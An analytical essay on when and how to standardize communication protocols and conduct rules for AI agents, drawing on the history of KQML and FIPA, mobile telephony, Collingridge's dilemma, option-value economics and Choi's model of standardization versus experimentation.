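An early choice can outlast the reasons for it. Cabral and Kretschmer give the example of nuclear reactors in *Standards battles and public policy*. In the late 1950s engineers had about a dozen technologies to choose from, and none was clearly superior. The US Navy adopted light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, for its submarines. By the time a civilian market emerged, light water was so far ahead that the industry could no longer adopt another technology. The economist Robin Cowan wrote in 1990 that light water dominated the market even though people considered it inferior to other designs.

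A reactor that suits a submarine may not suit a power station, yet the Navy's choice of reactor shaped civilian energy even though no committee had declared it a standard. A government department or large retailer that picks an agent protocol for its own purposes could have a similar effect.

Early intervention can also turn out well. The US Department of Agriculture once backed integrated pest management, one of several competing ways to control pests. Farmers had little reason to differ from their neighbours, so the practice lasted after the support ended. Cowan and Philip Gunby judged it the best available outcome. These two cases show that a brief early push can have lasting effects, but they are too few to show how often it locks in the wrong practice.

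The people who write a standard may write it to benefit themselves. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that standards can become trade barriers if incumbents capture them or if small firms cannot afford to comply. The temptation is stronger with conduct rules, because a rule that splits the gain unequally can be just as stable as a fair one. For example, a company whose agents mostly buy things would like a rule that favours buyers.

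Firms' early ignorance of which rule favours them offers only limited protection. A supermarket already knows that its agents will mostly buy from suppliers, and an airline knows that its agents will mostly sell seats. When a rule sets buyers against sellers, firms like these can often already tell which version would favour them.

### The agent languages of the 1990s

The closest precedent for a cooperation standard is an earlier attempt by researchers to give agents a common language. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of US defence research in the early 1990s. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), KQML and its successors were designed to provide a standard "envelope" for messages and a shared set of message types. A KQML message included the names of its sender and receiver, some content, and the purpose of that content, such as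 telling the receiver a fact or asking for one.

The message types drew on the work of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who observed that people perform actions by speaking. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The window is open", which can convey information, ask someone to close the window or warn about the cold. A label on the message removes the doubt if everyone understands the label the same way. KQML's designers did not define its labels precisely enough, so developers interpreted them differently and the language split into dialects. In 1998, agents from different vendors still could not interpret each other's messages.

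The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards body founded in 1996, tried to prevent dialects by giving every message type an exact meaning. Its own language, FIPA-ACL, ratified in 2000, defined these meanings in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. To "inform" another agent that stock was low, for example, the sender had to believe it and intend the recipient to believe it too. The sender also had to believe that the recipient did not already know (Singh 2018, *Service-Oriented Computing*).

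These definitions assumed that agents had beliefs and intentions and that they were sincere. They came largely from Arcol, an earlier language that France Télécom had designed for a program that talks to its user. Such a program has no reason to lie, but a sales agent might. Arcol's rules would have caused trouble even for honest traders. A seller often repeats the agreed price to close a deal, but an Arcol agent could not do so, because it would believe that the buyer already knew the price. FIPA had in effect put a conduct rule inside a message protocol, and the rule suited helpful assistants better than negotiators.

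Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, published the most important objection in 1998, while FIPA was still working on its standard. He argued that an outside observer cannot check whether an agent complies with a rule about its beliefs. An auditor could read the message about low stock and visit the warehouse but still not know what the program believed, because most programs have no component that anyone could identify as a list of beliefs. Nobody could therefore disprove a firm's claim that its agent complied, and the problem is no easier with a language model.

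In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh proposed defining messages in social terms instead. Under this approach, a price quote commits the seller to honour the price if the buyer accepts within a fixed period. Anyone with a record of the messages and the payment can check whether the seller did so. The seller does not have to reveal any code, whereas the makers of programs A and B must. This suggests that some conduct rules need not wait for a better understanding of how agents work inside.

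### How much of the failure was due to timing

FIPA-ACL became well known among academic researchers, and software platforms such as JADE and JACK supported it. But *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* finds that few people used it outside universities and defence. Du and colleagues describe both languages as largely research prototypes, and Bădică and colleagues call FIPA's standards a failed attempt. Only part of the evidence supports the conclusion that FIPA acted too soon.

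The best evidence that FIPA's standards were badly timed is how much computing changed afterwards. FIPA's agents needed an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the terms of a subject and how they relate. Specialists had to write these by hand, and *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) says that depending on them made the agents' languages hard to extend and to connect to later web services. Language models, which no committee in 2000 could have planned for, then allowed agents to understand ordinary sentences. Samuele Marro, a researcher at Oxford, argued on a web standards mailing list that ontology-based languages "do not map well" to agents built on language models (Marro, 2025).

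Today's protocols differ from FIPA-ACL in exactly these respects. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) explains that MCP and A2A trade formal precision about meaning for ease of use over the web. They use simple structured text to describe what an agent or tool can do, and leave a language model to interpret it. An O'Reilly article lists reliance on existing, widely understood standards among A2A's founding principles. *Coral Protocol* (2025) reports that developers prefer light formats or plain language to the logic-based messages of KQML and FIPA, though it comes from the builders of a newer protocol, who have an interest in that conclusion.

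Other faults had little to do with timing. Singh had explained the problem of checking beliefs two years before FIPA ratified its language, so the drafters did not need more experience to discover it. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a FIPA message could name the ontology it used, but FIPA offered no procedure for agents whose ontologies differed. If one agent took "delivery date" to mean the day of dispatch and another took it to mean the day of arrival, they might see from the label that their vocabularies differed, but the label would not help them agree on a date. Du and colleagues add that neither language dealt with internet-wide addresses, verifiable identity or governance. People could have recognised these gaps in the 1990s, and waiting longer would not necessarily have filled them.

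KQML's history also counts against waiting. Its users had years to agree on common meanings for its message types, but developed dialects instead. Singh nevertheless ended his 1998 critique with advice that fits the case for waiting. He told developers to start building systems, and expected the strongest standards to come from markets that used agents heavily.

FIPA's failure also did less harm than advocates of waiting might fear. It wasted effort, but it did not force a bad language on anyone, and Google and Anthropic were free to ignore it 25 years later. IBM reused some of the better ideas, including explicit message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer. An early standard that few people adopt locks in very little. The nuclear case was different because a powerful buyer backed its choice with large orders.

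The reaction against FIPA may have gone too far. Yuan and colleagues examined 18 current protocols and found that most handle delivery and format well but offer little help with meaning. In their example, an agent receives the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". The protocol delivers the message correctly but doesn't prompt the agent to ask which Springfield. A capable language model may well ask anyway, but not every agent will.

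### Mobile telephones in Europe and the United States

Mobile telephony is a rare case where early standardization and waiting can be compared in the same industry. European authorities mandated a common standard, GSM, very early for the second-generation digital networks of the 1990s, while the US Federal Communications Commission let several standards compete. Cabral and Kretschmer report that Europeans took up mobile phones faster, at roughly comparable prices. European customers could also use their phones outside their own provider's area much more easily.

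These advantages faded. By the mid-2000s, adoption had reached similar levels in both markets, and American phones worked almost seamlessly across networks. Both of the competing third-generation standards then used a technology called CDMA. GSM gives each call its own time slots on a radio channel, whereas CDMA lets calls share the same frequencies at once and separates them by code. CDMA had survived the competition between standards in the United States. The American industry association had endorsed a time-slot system in January 1989, before Qualcomm demonstrated CDMA to the industry, so an early American mandate would probably have shut CDMA out.

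This history partly supports both sides of the timing debate. Europe's early choice gave millions of people better service for years, which is the compatibility benefit that supporters of early standards promise. American customers had worse service while the industry tested an alternative that later proved valuable. But the two markets also differed in other ways. For example, American subscribers usually paid to receive calls as well as to make them, which may have slowed adoption under any standard.

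Europe arguably did best. It had the early benefits of a single standard, then adopted the technology that American competition had kept alive. It could do this because another large market had chosen differently and because each new generation of phones required new equipment anyway. If both markets had mandated the same system in 1989, neither would have had CDMA to adopt later. For AI agents, this suggests that one industry or region could settle on a standard while others experiment. That division will be harder to maintain when agents trade across a global internet, and their protocols have no scheduled replacement date.

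### Bad practices can win too

Use does not always produce good rules, because a worse rule can keep spreading once most of the market follows it, as with programs A and B. Sugden did not claim that the conventions that emerge are the best available. Language models may add further distortions, since Bădică and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of models developed collective biases that their individual members lacked.

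Several works on agent protocols share this concern. In arguing for interoperability, *Position* mentions early cloud computing services, which became dominant although their makers had not prioritised openness. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* warns that proprietary protocols could lock in the design of robots and other machines that owners cannot replace every two years. *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards* describes a general trade-off in which formal standards have higher quality and greater legitimacy but take longer to develop. However, it assumes the higher quality from the start, and FIPA shows that a formal body can produce a poor standard.

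Supporters of waiting can reply that they do not have to accept whatever emerges. IETF engineers redesigned Google's version of QUIC in the light of experience rather than simply approving it. Governments can also act while they wait. The economic historian Paul David suggested in 1987 that public policy could "try to delay the market from committing" to one standard. Cabral and Kretschmer, whose formal model supports this advice under certain conditions, give the example of public agencies that adopted Linux when Windows was the dominant operating system. As large customers, these agencies could help an alternative survive, or at least reduce their own dependence on one supplier.

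This reply works better for message protocols than for conduct rules. Google controlled both a major browser and many of the servers it connected to, so it could move a large share of QUIC's traffic to the new version. A big public buyer can insist that its agents support two message protocols. It is harder to see who could keep the market open for conduct rules. Customers do not buy them separately, firms may not disclose which ones their agents follow, and a firm that profits from an unfair rule will resist any redesign.

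## The case for early standards built to be corrected

Some people would set rules early and expect a few to be wrong, as long as the errors can be found soon and undone easily. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, which deals with robots, vehicles and medical devices, recommends early standards but warns that a badly timed one can do as much damage as a proprietary one. It therefore calls for "stable abstractions, incremental deployment, and long-term evolvability". A standards body would still need procedures to achieve these aims, and Collingridge offered some guidance on this in 1980.

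### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can discover that a theory is false but can never prove it true. Collingridge likewise thought that nobody can show in advance that a decision about new technology is right, so a good decision is one whose mistakes do little harm before somebody corrects them. Croy reports that Collingridge called a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the harm it does is small and easy to undo. The *correctability* of a standard is how quickly and cheaply people can find and fix its errors.

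Conduct rules are hard to correct because their faults cause no error messages. If a rule gave buyers slightly too much, people would notice only by comparing the outcomes of many deals between many firms. A conduct rule can therefore be corrected only if it comes with records that outsiders can examine.

Collingridge also wanted technologies to be easy to control. Genus and Stirling explain that this means being able to change a technology's whole direction quickly and at low cost, as well as fix particular faults. When people cannot estimate the cost of a remedy in advance, Collingridge advised them to choose options with low fixed costs, because they lose less if they have to abandon them. How easily a firm can change a conduct rule depends largely on where developers put it. A firm can replace a rule in an agent's written instructions, or in a separate program that checks each action,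 without changing the model. But if developers train the rule into the model, as Hammond and colleagues did with American and Indian driving rules, they may have to retrain and retest the model.

For Collingridge, flexibility means keeping other options available. He preferred many small power stations to a few huge ones, even though small ones lose economies of scale. The equivalent for a cooperation standard would be several independent implementations and more than one organisation able to certify that agents comply. These cost money to maintain, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

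Finally, a technology tolerates error if a wrong choice leaves people almost as well off as the right one. The "prudent" program described earlier does badly by this measure, because a slightly stricter threshold could end its cooperation with a partner. A more tolerant rule would cooperate slightly less often as its partner became slightly less reliable.

Collingridge described one way errors stay hidden. Energy planners feared shortages, so they forecast high demand and built large power stations. Consumers then used the extra supply, which made the forecast look correct. Genus and Stirling call this the "hedging circle", after Collingridge. Something similar could happen with agents if every firm adopted a rule because it expected the others to. Wide adoption would look like proof that the rule worked, so reviewers should judge a standard by the outcomes of deals, not by how many agents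 follow it.

### Critics of the dilemma

Some critics think Collingridge exaggerated the problem his remedy was meant to solve. He saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian nuclear power among the successes of risk management. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a serious accident, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and each had several layers of protection. In other successful cases the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulation often came late, after millions of polluting cars were on the road, but it mostly caught up.

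The same article finds that control is harder when the harm works in a new way or depends mainly on how people respond to the technology. It also lists AI among the technologies that are too loosely defined to control easily. For agents, then, the dilemma should be mild for some rules, such as those against impersonation, which banks and courts have dealt with for centuries, and severe for others, such as those on bargaining, where an agent's behaviour depends on how other agents respond. Thousands of firms may also run agents, so a regulator could not supervise them as closely as it supervises a few dozen reactors.

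In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question how Collingridge framed his dilemma. They find three assumptions in it: a technology passes from an early stage to a late one, useful knowledge consists of predictions about its effects, and somebody outside the technology, such as a politician, controls it. They note that he was vague about what counts as early or late. They also argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so people can examine that purpose before anyone knows the effects.

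This criticism fits agents well. A firm that builds an agent to press suppliers for lower prices knows its purpose today, even if it can't predict how the suppliers' agents will react. The people who write agent standards are often insiders too, since they work for the companies that build the agents. But Liebert and Schmidt still defend Collingridge's remedies. Their main worry is that anyone who applied his criteria strictly might never develop a new technology. That worry has less force here, because the criteria would apply to a shared rule, and firms could keep building agents even if the rule didn't meet them.

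Other critics, including Ron Johnston in 1984 and Asle Kiran in 2012, thought that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. He replied to Johnston that an account of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling are largely sympathetic to him but point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give those people any influence. A small supplier that owns no agents may still lose money because its customers' agents follow a bad rule. Any plan to correct a standard has to give such a firm some way to complain.

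Croy's objection, the most practical one, is that correctability costs money, and a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial. Croy says a developer in complete ignorance has no reason to prefer the correctable option over one picked at random. He concludes that developers should make sure at least some of the alternatives they pursue are correctable.

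He is right that Collingridge cannot claim that we can foresee nothing and still justify the expense. But people setting standards for agents do have some foresight. Firms already know roughly what it costs to store logs or support two versions of a protocol, and they know that agents will sometimes break promises. They cannot estimate well how much harm a bad rule would do, so they will have to guess how much protection to buy.

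### Devices for keeping a standard open to change

The simplest way to keep a standard open to correction is to give it an expiry date, after which it lapses unless somebody renews it. The IETF's working drafts expire after six months. Expiry can also give people practice at making changes. In 2025 browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to cut the maximum life of a website's security certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages, by 2029, partly to push site owners into automating replacement. An owner who replaces certificates every few weeks can also replace a faulty one quickly.

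However, an expiry date doesn't ensure that the decision it forces is a good one. The US Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. If a committee misses its deadline, a cooperation standard may instead lapse, leaving agents that relied on it the day before without a shared rule.

With a review trigger, a standard's designers avoid an arbitrary review date by stating in advance what observation would reopen the decision. Medical researchers do this in clinical trials, where an independent board checks the results as they arrive. In 2002 a large American trial of hormone therapy ended more than three years early because the number of breast cancers had crossed a limit that the researchers had set beforehand. Setting the limit first made bad results harder to explain away. But a trigger catches only the harms that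 someone thought to measure, and Collingridge argued that people cannot list all the harms. A standard would therefore also need a way for affected parties to request a review for reasons that nobody foresaw.

Standards bodies can also publish a rule as experimental before giving it full status. The IETF did this in 2006 with SPF and Sender ID, two rival methods for detecting forged email. Both let a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send mail in its name. The IETF invited people to observe how the two methods fared over the next two years. In 2012 it concluded that SPF was widely used and Sender ID was not, and in 2014 it put SPF on the path to becoming a full standard. The experiment settled a dispute that the engineers had been unable to resolve by argument. But it took six years instead of two, and by then mail providers depended on SPF, so an unfavourable verdict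 would have been hard to act on.

Version negotiation lets old and new agents work together during a change. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a browser lists the versions it supports and the server picks one. Agent2Agent, which has already changed version, will need something similar. But the method works only if software handles unfamiliar versions properly. When engineers prepared TLS 1.3, they found that some servers and network equipment dropped any connection that listed a version they did not recognise, so they had to label the new version as 1.2 and put its real number in a separate field. Google's Chrome browser now adds random, meaningless values to the options it offers, so that developers notice faulty equipment before a real change depends on it.

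Negotiation can also be abused. In 2014 Google researchers showed that an attacker could make a browser and a server fall back to a 1996 version of the protocol that had a serious flaw. A seller's agent might similarly claim to support only an older conduct rule that favours sellers. A standard therefore needs a date after which agents must refuse the old version.

The remaining device is a trial before adoption. In *Towards experimental standardization for AI governance in the EU*, Prifti and Fosch-Villaronga (2024) propose testing the effects and effectiveness of the standards that support European AI law before anyone adopts them. They call this experimental standardization, and think it would fill gaps in what standards bodies know about AI and make the resulting standards more legitimate. It is still a proposal, but applied to agents it might mean running a simulated market twice, with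 the same buyers and sellers but different bargaining rules, and comparing the results. Rahwan and colleagues, who ran experiments on self-driving cars before anyone could buy one, warn that people in such studies may not behave as real users later will. Today's agents may likewise behave differently in trials from agents in later real use.

The EU's regulatory sandboxes come closest in practice to early standards built to be corrected. In a sandbox, a company tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Eguiluz and colleagues note that the authority can suspend the test if serious problems appear, and that Spain has opened a sandbox for high-risk systems. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) treats sandboxes as one of several ways for regulators to learn from practice and adapt their rules. It also reports a fear that sandboxes do not give companies the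 immunity they need, because other EU regulations still apply. Sandboxes test products against existing rules, so an authority would have to adapt the sandboxes to test the rules themselves.

Many standards also keep a small mandatory core and leave extensions to individual firms, so there is less to agree on at the start.

### A rule about keeping promises

Suppose a standards body adopts the conduct rule "Honour any commitment that can be verified." Each commitment would specify who owes what to whom, by when, and which record will show whether they delivered. A promise to deliver 500 valves by 3 March would count, because a delivery record would show whether it was kept, but a promise to "give your orders priority" would not. The rule follows Singh's advice to define messages by what outsiders can check, and it seems about as safe as an early conduct rule could be.

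It still contains a serious mistake, because a threat such as "Pay by Friday or I will publish your customer list" is also a verifiable commitment. An agent that must honour every verifiable commitment must carry out its threats, which makes them more believable and more profitable. A committee thinking of honest traders could easily miss this. The table lists what reviewers might monitor, with illustrative thresholds.

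| What reviewers would measure | Finding that would trigger a review | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to harm the other party unless it complies | Any confirmed case | Exclude threats from the rule |
| How often two auditors disagree about whether an agent kept a commitment | More than 2% of sampled commitments | Accept fewer kinds of record as proof |
| Share of deal value that rests on promises outside the agreed format | A rise of 10 percentage points in a year | Extend the format to the missing terms |
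| Losses from commitments that an agent made after someone tricked it | More than an agreed sum | Give owners a short time to cancel |

The share of deal value outside the format matters because firms could evade the rule by wording their important promises vaguely. Agents would then keep nearly all their verifiable commitments, and the rule would appear to work while achieving very little.

Auditors would not need to read every commitment. If one in a thousand is a threat, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one threat. Smaller samples take less work but cause more false alarms. Suppose that auditors would disagree about 1 per cent of all commitments, which is within the 2 per cent limit. A quarterly sample of 100 would still exceed that limit about 8 per cent of the time, giving almost an even chance of at least one needless review over two years. With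 quarterly samples of 1,000, that chance falls to just over 1 per cent.

Who should decide what to change is a harder question. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. On a standards committee with seats for buyers, sellers, consumers and a public authority, vetoes would protect each group from a harmful revision, but they would also let any group that profits from a mistake block its correction. To reduce this problem, the committee could agree that once a finding crosses its threshold, the faulty clause will stop applying to new commitments after 90 days unless the committee votes to keep it. Sellers who gained from the fault could then no longer preserve it by stalling. But a firm that disliked a good clause might stage disputes to get rid of it, so auditors would have to choose the sample themselves and limit how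 much of it comes from any one firm.

While old and new versions were both in use, agents would label each commitment with the version they made it under. The seller would still owe the 500 valves if a new version appeared in February. For new deals, two agents would compare the versions they support and rely only on the kinds of commitment that both honour. Suppose that one deal in ten depends on a clause that has changed. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an old agent and a new one would each get 3 points from each of nine deals and 1 point from the tenth, an average of 2.8, compared with the 1 point that programs A and B each got whenever they met.

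That works if a revision adds or removes whole kinds of commitment, but not if it changes what an existing kind means. If "delivery date" meant the day of dispatch in version 1 and the day of arrival in version 2, each agent could sincerely believe the other had broken a commitment. The drafters could prevent this by giving the new meaning a new name.

But negotiation doesn't solve the problem of threats. An agent running the old version would still carry out its threat against an agent running the new one. For a fault this serious, the committee would have to withdraw the old clause immediately, and other agents would have to refuse to deal with any agent that still followed it.

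### Objections to provisional rules

People who know that a rule may change have less reason to rely on it. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. An agent that defects gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It therefore does at least as well by cooperating if it expects at least one more round on average, which means the chance of another round must be at least one half after each round.

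The worst case is a fixed expiry date with nothing to follow it. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both agents defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain date does less harm. If the chance of another round is 0.9 and each time there is a one-in-five chance that a revision ends the arrangement, the chance that the arrangement continues is 0.72, which is enough to sustain cooperation. If the chance of another round is only 0.55, the result is 0.44 and cooperation collapses. Provisional rules should therefore suit firms that trade constantly better than firms that seldom meet. The calculation overstates the harm, because it treats every revision as the end of cooperation, when most would change only one clause.

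Renewing a standard by default removes the known last round, and tying each commitment to its version of the standard protects promises agents have already made. Neither helps a firm deciding whether to spend five years building software around a rule that might last two. Some firms will wait for a permanent rule, so the standards body will have less experience to learn from.

Another objection is that powerful firms can capture the reviews. Large companies can send staff to every meeting, while small suppliers and consumers usually can't. Frequent reviews give the large companies more chances to rewrite a standard. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports a call for the European Commission to preside over drafting some digital standards for this reason. The EU has already moved in that direction.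 *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) finds that the EU has intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, and that its officials have joined working groups, especially on fundamental rights.

Public officials can balance the influence of companies, but capture may also happen through expertise. Genus and Stirling retell Collingridge's example of a leading authority on lead who dominated the field in the 1930s so thoroughly that his findings fixed a mistaken safety limit. Most people who understand how AI agents bargain may work for the firms that sell them. Published thresholds and independent sampling make bad results harder to ignore, but they don't help if those firms chose the thresholds. This objection is only partly answered, though it also applies to permanent standards, where the process needs to be captured only once.

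The last objection is that provisional rules also become hard to change. For years, developers put "X-" in front of the names of unofficial message fields to mark them as temporary. Some of these fields became popular, and renaming them would have broken the software that used them. In 2012 the IETF advised developers to stop using the prefix. Marking the fields as temporary had not made them easier to change.

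Expiry dates and experimental status achieve little if nobody has to act on them. Version negotiation does more because it reduces the cost of change, but only if firms use it often enough to keep it working. A standards body could schedule a minor revision every year for this purpose, even when nothing serious was wrong. Firms would pay for some changes they did not need, which is the kind of expense Croy doubted anyone could justify in advance.

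Even regular practice would not help much with some machines. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* points out that AI models and their tools change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices stay in service for years or decades. It also notes that frequent updates can require fresh certification. A hospital robot's maker might have to recertify it before it could follow a revised rule. A provisional rule for such machines may therefore stay in force as long as the hardware lasts.

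## What waiting is worth: a model of the choice

The three positions on timing differ mainly in their estimates of how much agents lose without a common rule, how much can be learned from use about which rule is better, and how much it costs to change a rule later. Economic models that weigh such quantities are far simpler than any real market, but they show how large each quantity must be to change the decision.

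### The value of deciding later

Suppose a government must decide whether to build on wild land. It can still build later if it waits, but it cannot get the wilderness back once it has built. Analysts used to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and choose the option with the larger total. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method undervalues leaving the land alone, because a government that waits can learn more before choosing. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument and says he had used the older method himself.

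The same reasoning applies to a conduct rule that a standards body could adopt this year or next. Suppose the rule would bring a gain of 2 in its first year and nobody could withdraw it once it was in force. After the first year, it would bring a further gain of 10 if capable agents respect it, or a loss of 6 if they learn to exploit it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Adopting the rule now is worth 2 + (10 − 6)/2 = 4 on average. If the body waits and learns during the year how agents respond, it gives up the first-year gain of 2 but adopts the rule only if agents respect it. Waiting is therefore worth 10/2 = 5 on average, which is 1 more than adopting the rule now.

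If the body waited but learned nothing, it would still adopt the rule next year, with an average value of 2. The knowledge is worth 5 − 2 = 3. This is the *option value of waiting*, the expected gain from being able to decide later with better information, and the body must weigh it against the 2 it loses through delay. Some economists use the name for the net figure, here 1. Fisher treated the two definitions as equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. The 3 measures what learning is worth to someone who has waited, and the net figure measures whether waiting was worthwhile.

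Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. In the example, adopting now is better on average than waiting unless there is at least a two-thirds chance that the year's experience will settle how agents respond.

Waiting must also keep the choice open, as it does when a government leaves wild land alone while it decides what to do. Firms, however, go on building agents while a committee deliberates. If there is more than a one-in-five chance that some other practice will take hold during the year and shut the rule out, the body again does better to adopt now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a similar complication with global warming, where damage may grow while governments wait for better science. Competition can also weaken the case for waiting. *Can Greater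 Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) found that when there is an advantage to being first, the risk that a rival will move sooner reduces the option value of waiting and may eliminate it. A company that hopes to own the leading agent protocol may therefore rush even if everyone would gain from more experience.

Advocates of correctable standards would object to the assumption that nobody can withdraw the rule. If the body could withdraw it next year at a loss of less than 4, adopting now would be better. With a loss of 1, for example, adopting now is worth 2 + (10 − 1)/2 = 6.5, compared with 5 for waiting.

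Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD chapter cites research on Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the value of the chance to learn first was more than three-quarters of the average amount people would pay. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for agent standards.

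### Trying two standards or agreeing on one

The land example has a single decision maker, whereas a standard is useful only if several parties adopt it. *Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) models that situation. Two users choose between two incompatible technologies, A and B, over two periods. For agents, the users could be two firms and the technologies two conduct rules. Each technology has a value of its own, which is the same for both users and unknown until one of them has used the technology.

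Four other quantities matter:

- θ (theta) is the compatibility benefit, which each user gets in any period when both use the same technology.
- s is the switching cost, which a user pays to change technology after the first period.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the weight of a second-period gain relative to a first-period one. At 1 they count equally.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two values. At 0, the value of A gives no clue to the value of B. At 1, the two are always the same.

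The users can agree on one technology at the start, before they know what either is worth (*ex ante standardization*). Or each can try a different technology and hope that whoever has the worse one will switch (*ex post standardization*).

Suppose each technology is independently worth either 10 or 0 per period, with equal probability. Let s be 6, δ be 1 and θ be 0.5. If the users agree early, each can expect 5 from the technology and 0.5 from compatibility in each period, or 11 in total.

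If the users try both technologies, each expects only 5 in the first period because the technologies are incompatible. In the second period there are four equally likely cases. If both technologies are worth 10, neither user switches and each gets 10. If both are worth 0, each gets 0. If a user has the good technology and its partner has the bad one, the partner switches and the user gets 10.5. If the user has the bad one and its partner has the good one, the user pays 6 to switch and gets 4.5. These average 6.25, for a total of 11.25, so trying both is better by 0.25.

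If θ is 1 instead, agreeing early is worth 12 and trying both is worth 11.5, so the users should agree early. In general, with a high value vH and a low value vL that are equally likely, the gain from trying both first is

−θ[1 + δ(1 + ρ)/2] + δ(1 − ρ)/4 × (vH − vL − s)

The part with θ is the compatibility that the users lose. They lose it for the whole first period. With probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two values turn out to be equal, so neither user has a reason to switch and they lose it in the second period too. The rest is the gain from better information. With probability (1 − ρ)/4, a given user finds that it has the bad technology and its partner has the good one, so it switches and gains the difference in value, less the switching cost.

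The table changes one quantity at a time from the case with θ = 0.5. The last column shows where the two courses are equally good.

| Change | Gain from trying both | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.25 | |
| θ = 1 | −0.5 | θ = 0.67 |
| ρ = 0.5 | −0.375 | ρ = 0.2 |
| δ = 0.5 | −0.125 | δ = 0.67 |
| s = 8 | −0.25 | s = 7 |
| Values of 9 or 1 instead of 10 or 0 | −0.25 | A difference of 9 |

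Two message formats that do much the same job have similar values, so ρ is high and the difference between a good format and a bad one is small. Agents that use different formats cannot talk to each other without a translator, so θ is large. Both favour agreeing early. Two rules for splitting a gain may rest on quite different ideas, which makes ρ lower and the possible difference larger. But agents with clashing conduct rules also lose a lot, as programs A and B did, so in the model, trying several conduct rules is worthwhile only if the difference between a good rule and a bad one is large enough to outweigh those losses.

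### When switching is cheap

The formula depends on Choi's assumption that two users who agreed on A and found it bad would not move together to B, because B is still untested and the switching cost is too high. This assumption matters for correctable standards. With the numbers above, B is worth 5 more than a bad A on average, and the switching cost s is 6, so the users stay with A. If s were below 5, they would move.

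Choi correctly says that his main results don't depend on the assumption. But dropping it adds the third position on timing to the model. In the table, θ stays at 0.5 and users who agreed early can leave a bad technology together.

| Switching cost | Total if they agree early | Total if they try both | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.25 | Agree, then move together if the choice was bad |
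| 4 | 11.5 | 11.75 | Try both |
| 6 | 11 | 11.25 | Try both |
| 8 | 11 | 10.75 | Agree, and keep the choice |

When s is below 3, switching is easy enough that the users don't need to run two technologies side by side. They can try one after the other and stay compatible throughout. This is the argument for early standards built to be corrected, and devices such as version negotiation are meant to get s that low. When s is above 7, a trial isn't worthwhile, because switching would be too hard for a user who learned that it had chosen badly. Trying both side by side is best only when s is between 3 and 7.

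This differs from the land example, where a choice that is hard to reverse is a reason to wait because only building commits the government. In Choi's model, users commit themselves by trying a technology, because they train staff and write software for it. A high switching cost therefore makes trials less attractive. For agents, people who cite entrenchment as a reason for caution and people who cite it as a reason for haste may both be reasoning correctly. They disagree about whether firms can experiment without committing themselves to what they try.

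### Why users may agree too early

Choi's main result is that users choose early standardization more often than would be best for them jointly. They do so because, after a trial, one user may refuse a switch that would benefit the pair. Suppose the technologies turn out to be worth 8 and 5, with s = 6 and θ = 2. By switching, the user with the worse technology would gain 3 in value and 2 in compatibility but pay 6, a net loss of 1, so it refuses. Its partner would have gained 2, so the switch would have made them jointly better off by 1.

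A user acting in its own interest switches only if the difference in value exceeds s − θ, but the two users together gain from the switch whenever the difference exceeds s − 2θ. When the difference falls between these limits, they stay incompatible although one standard would serve them better. If they foresee this, a trial looks less attractive, and they may agree early on a technology that neither understands. The problem does not appear in the example with values of 10 or 0, because the difference there is always 10 or 0 and both limits lead to the same action.

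A different problem appears if the compatibility benefit exceeds the switching cost. Each user would then rather switch than stay incompatible, but would most prefer that the other switch. If their technologies are of similar value, both may hold out, or the user with the better technology may give in first.

The obvious remedy is for the partner to pay part of the cost of switching. In the example with values of 8 and 5, a payment of 1.5 would leave both better off. Choi rules out such payments, and quotes the economist H. Landis Gabel's remark that they are more common in economics journals than in industry. That may be too pessimistic for agents, because a large retailer can easily offer better terms to suppliers that convert their software. Payments are harder to arrange when thousands of small firms would each gain a little from one firm's switch, since none of them has much reason to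 pay.

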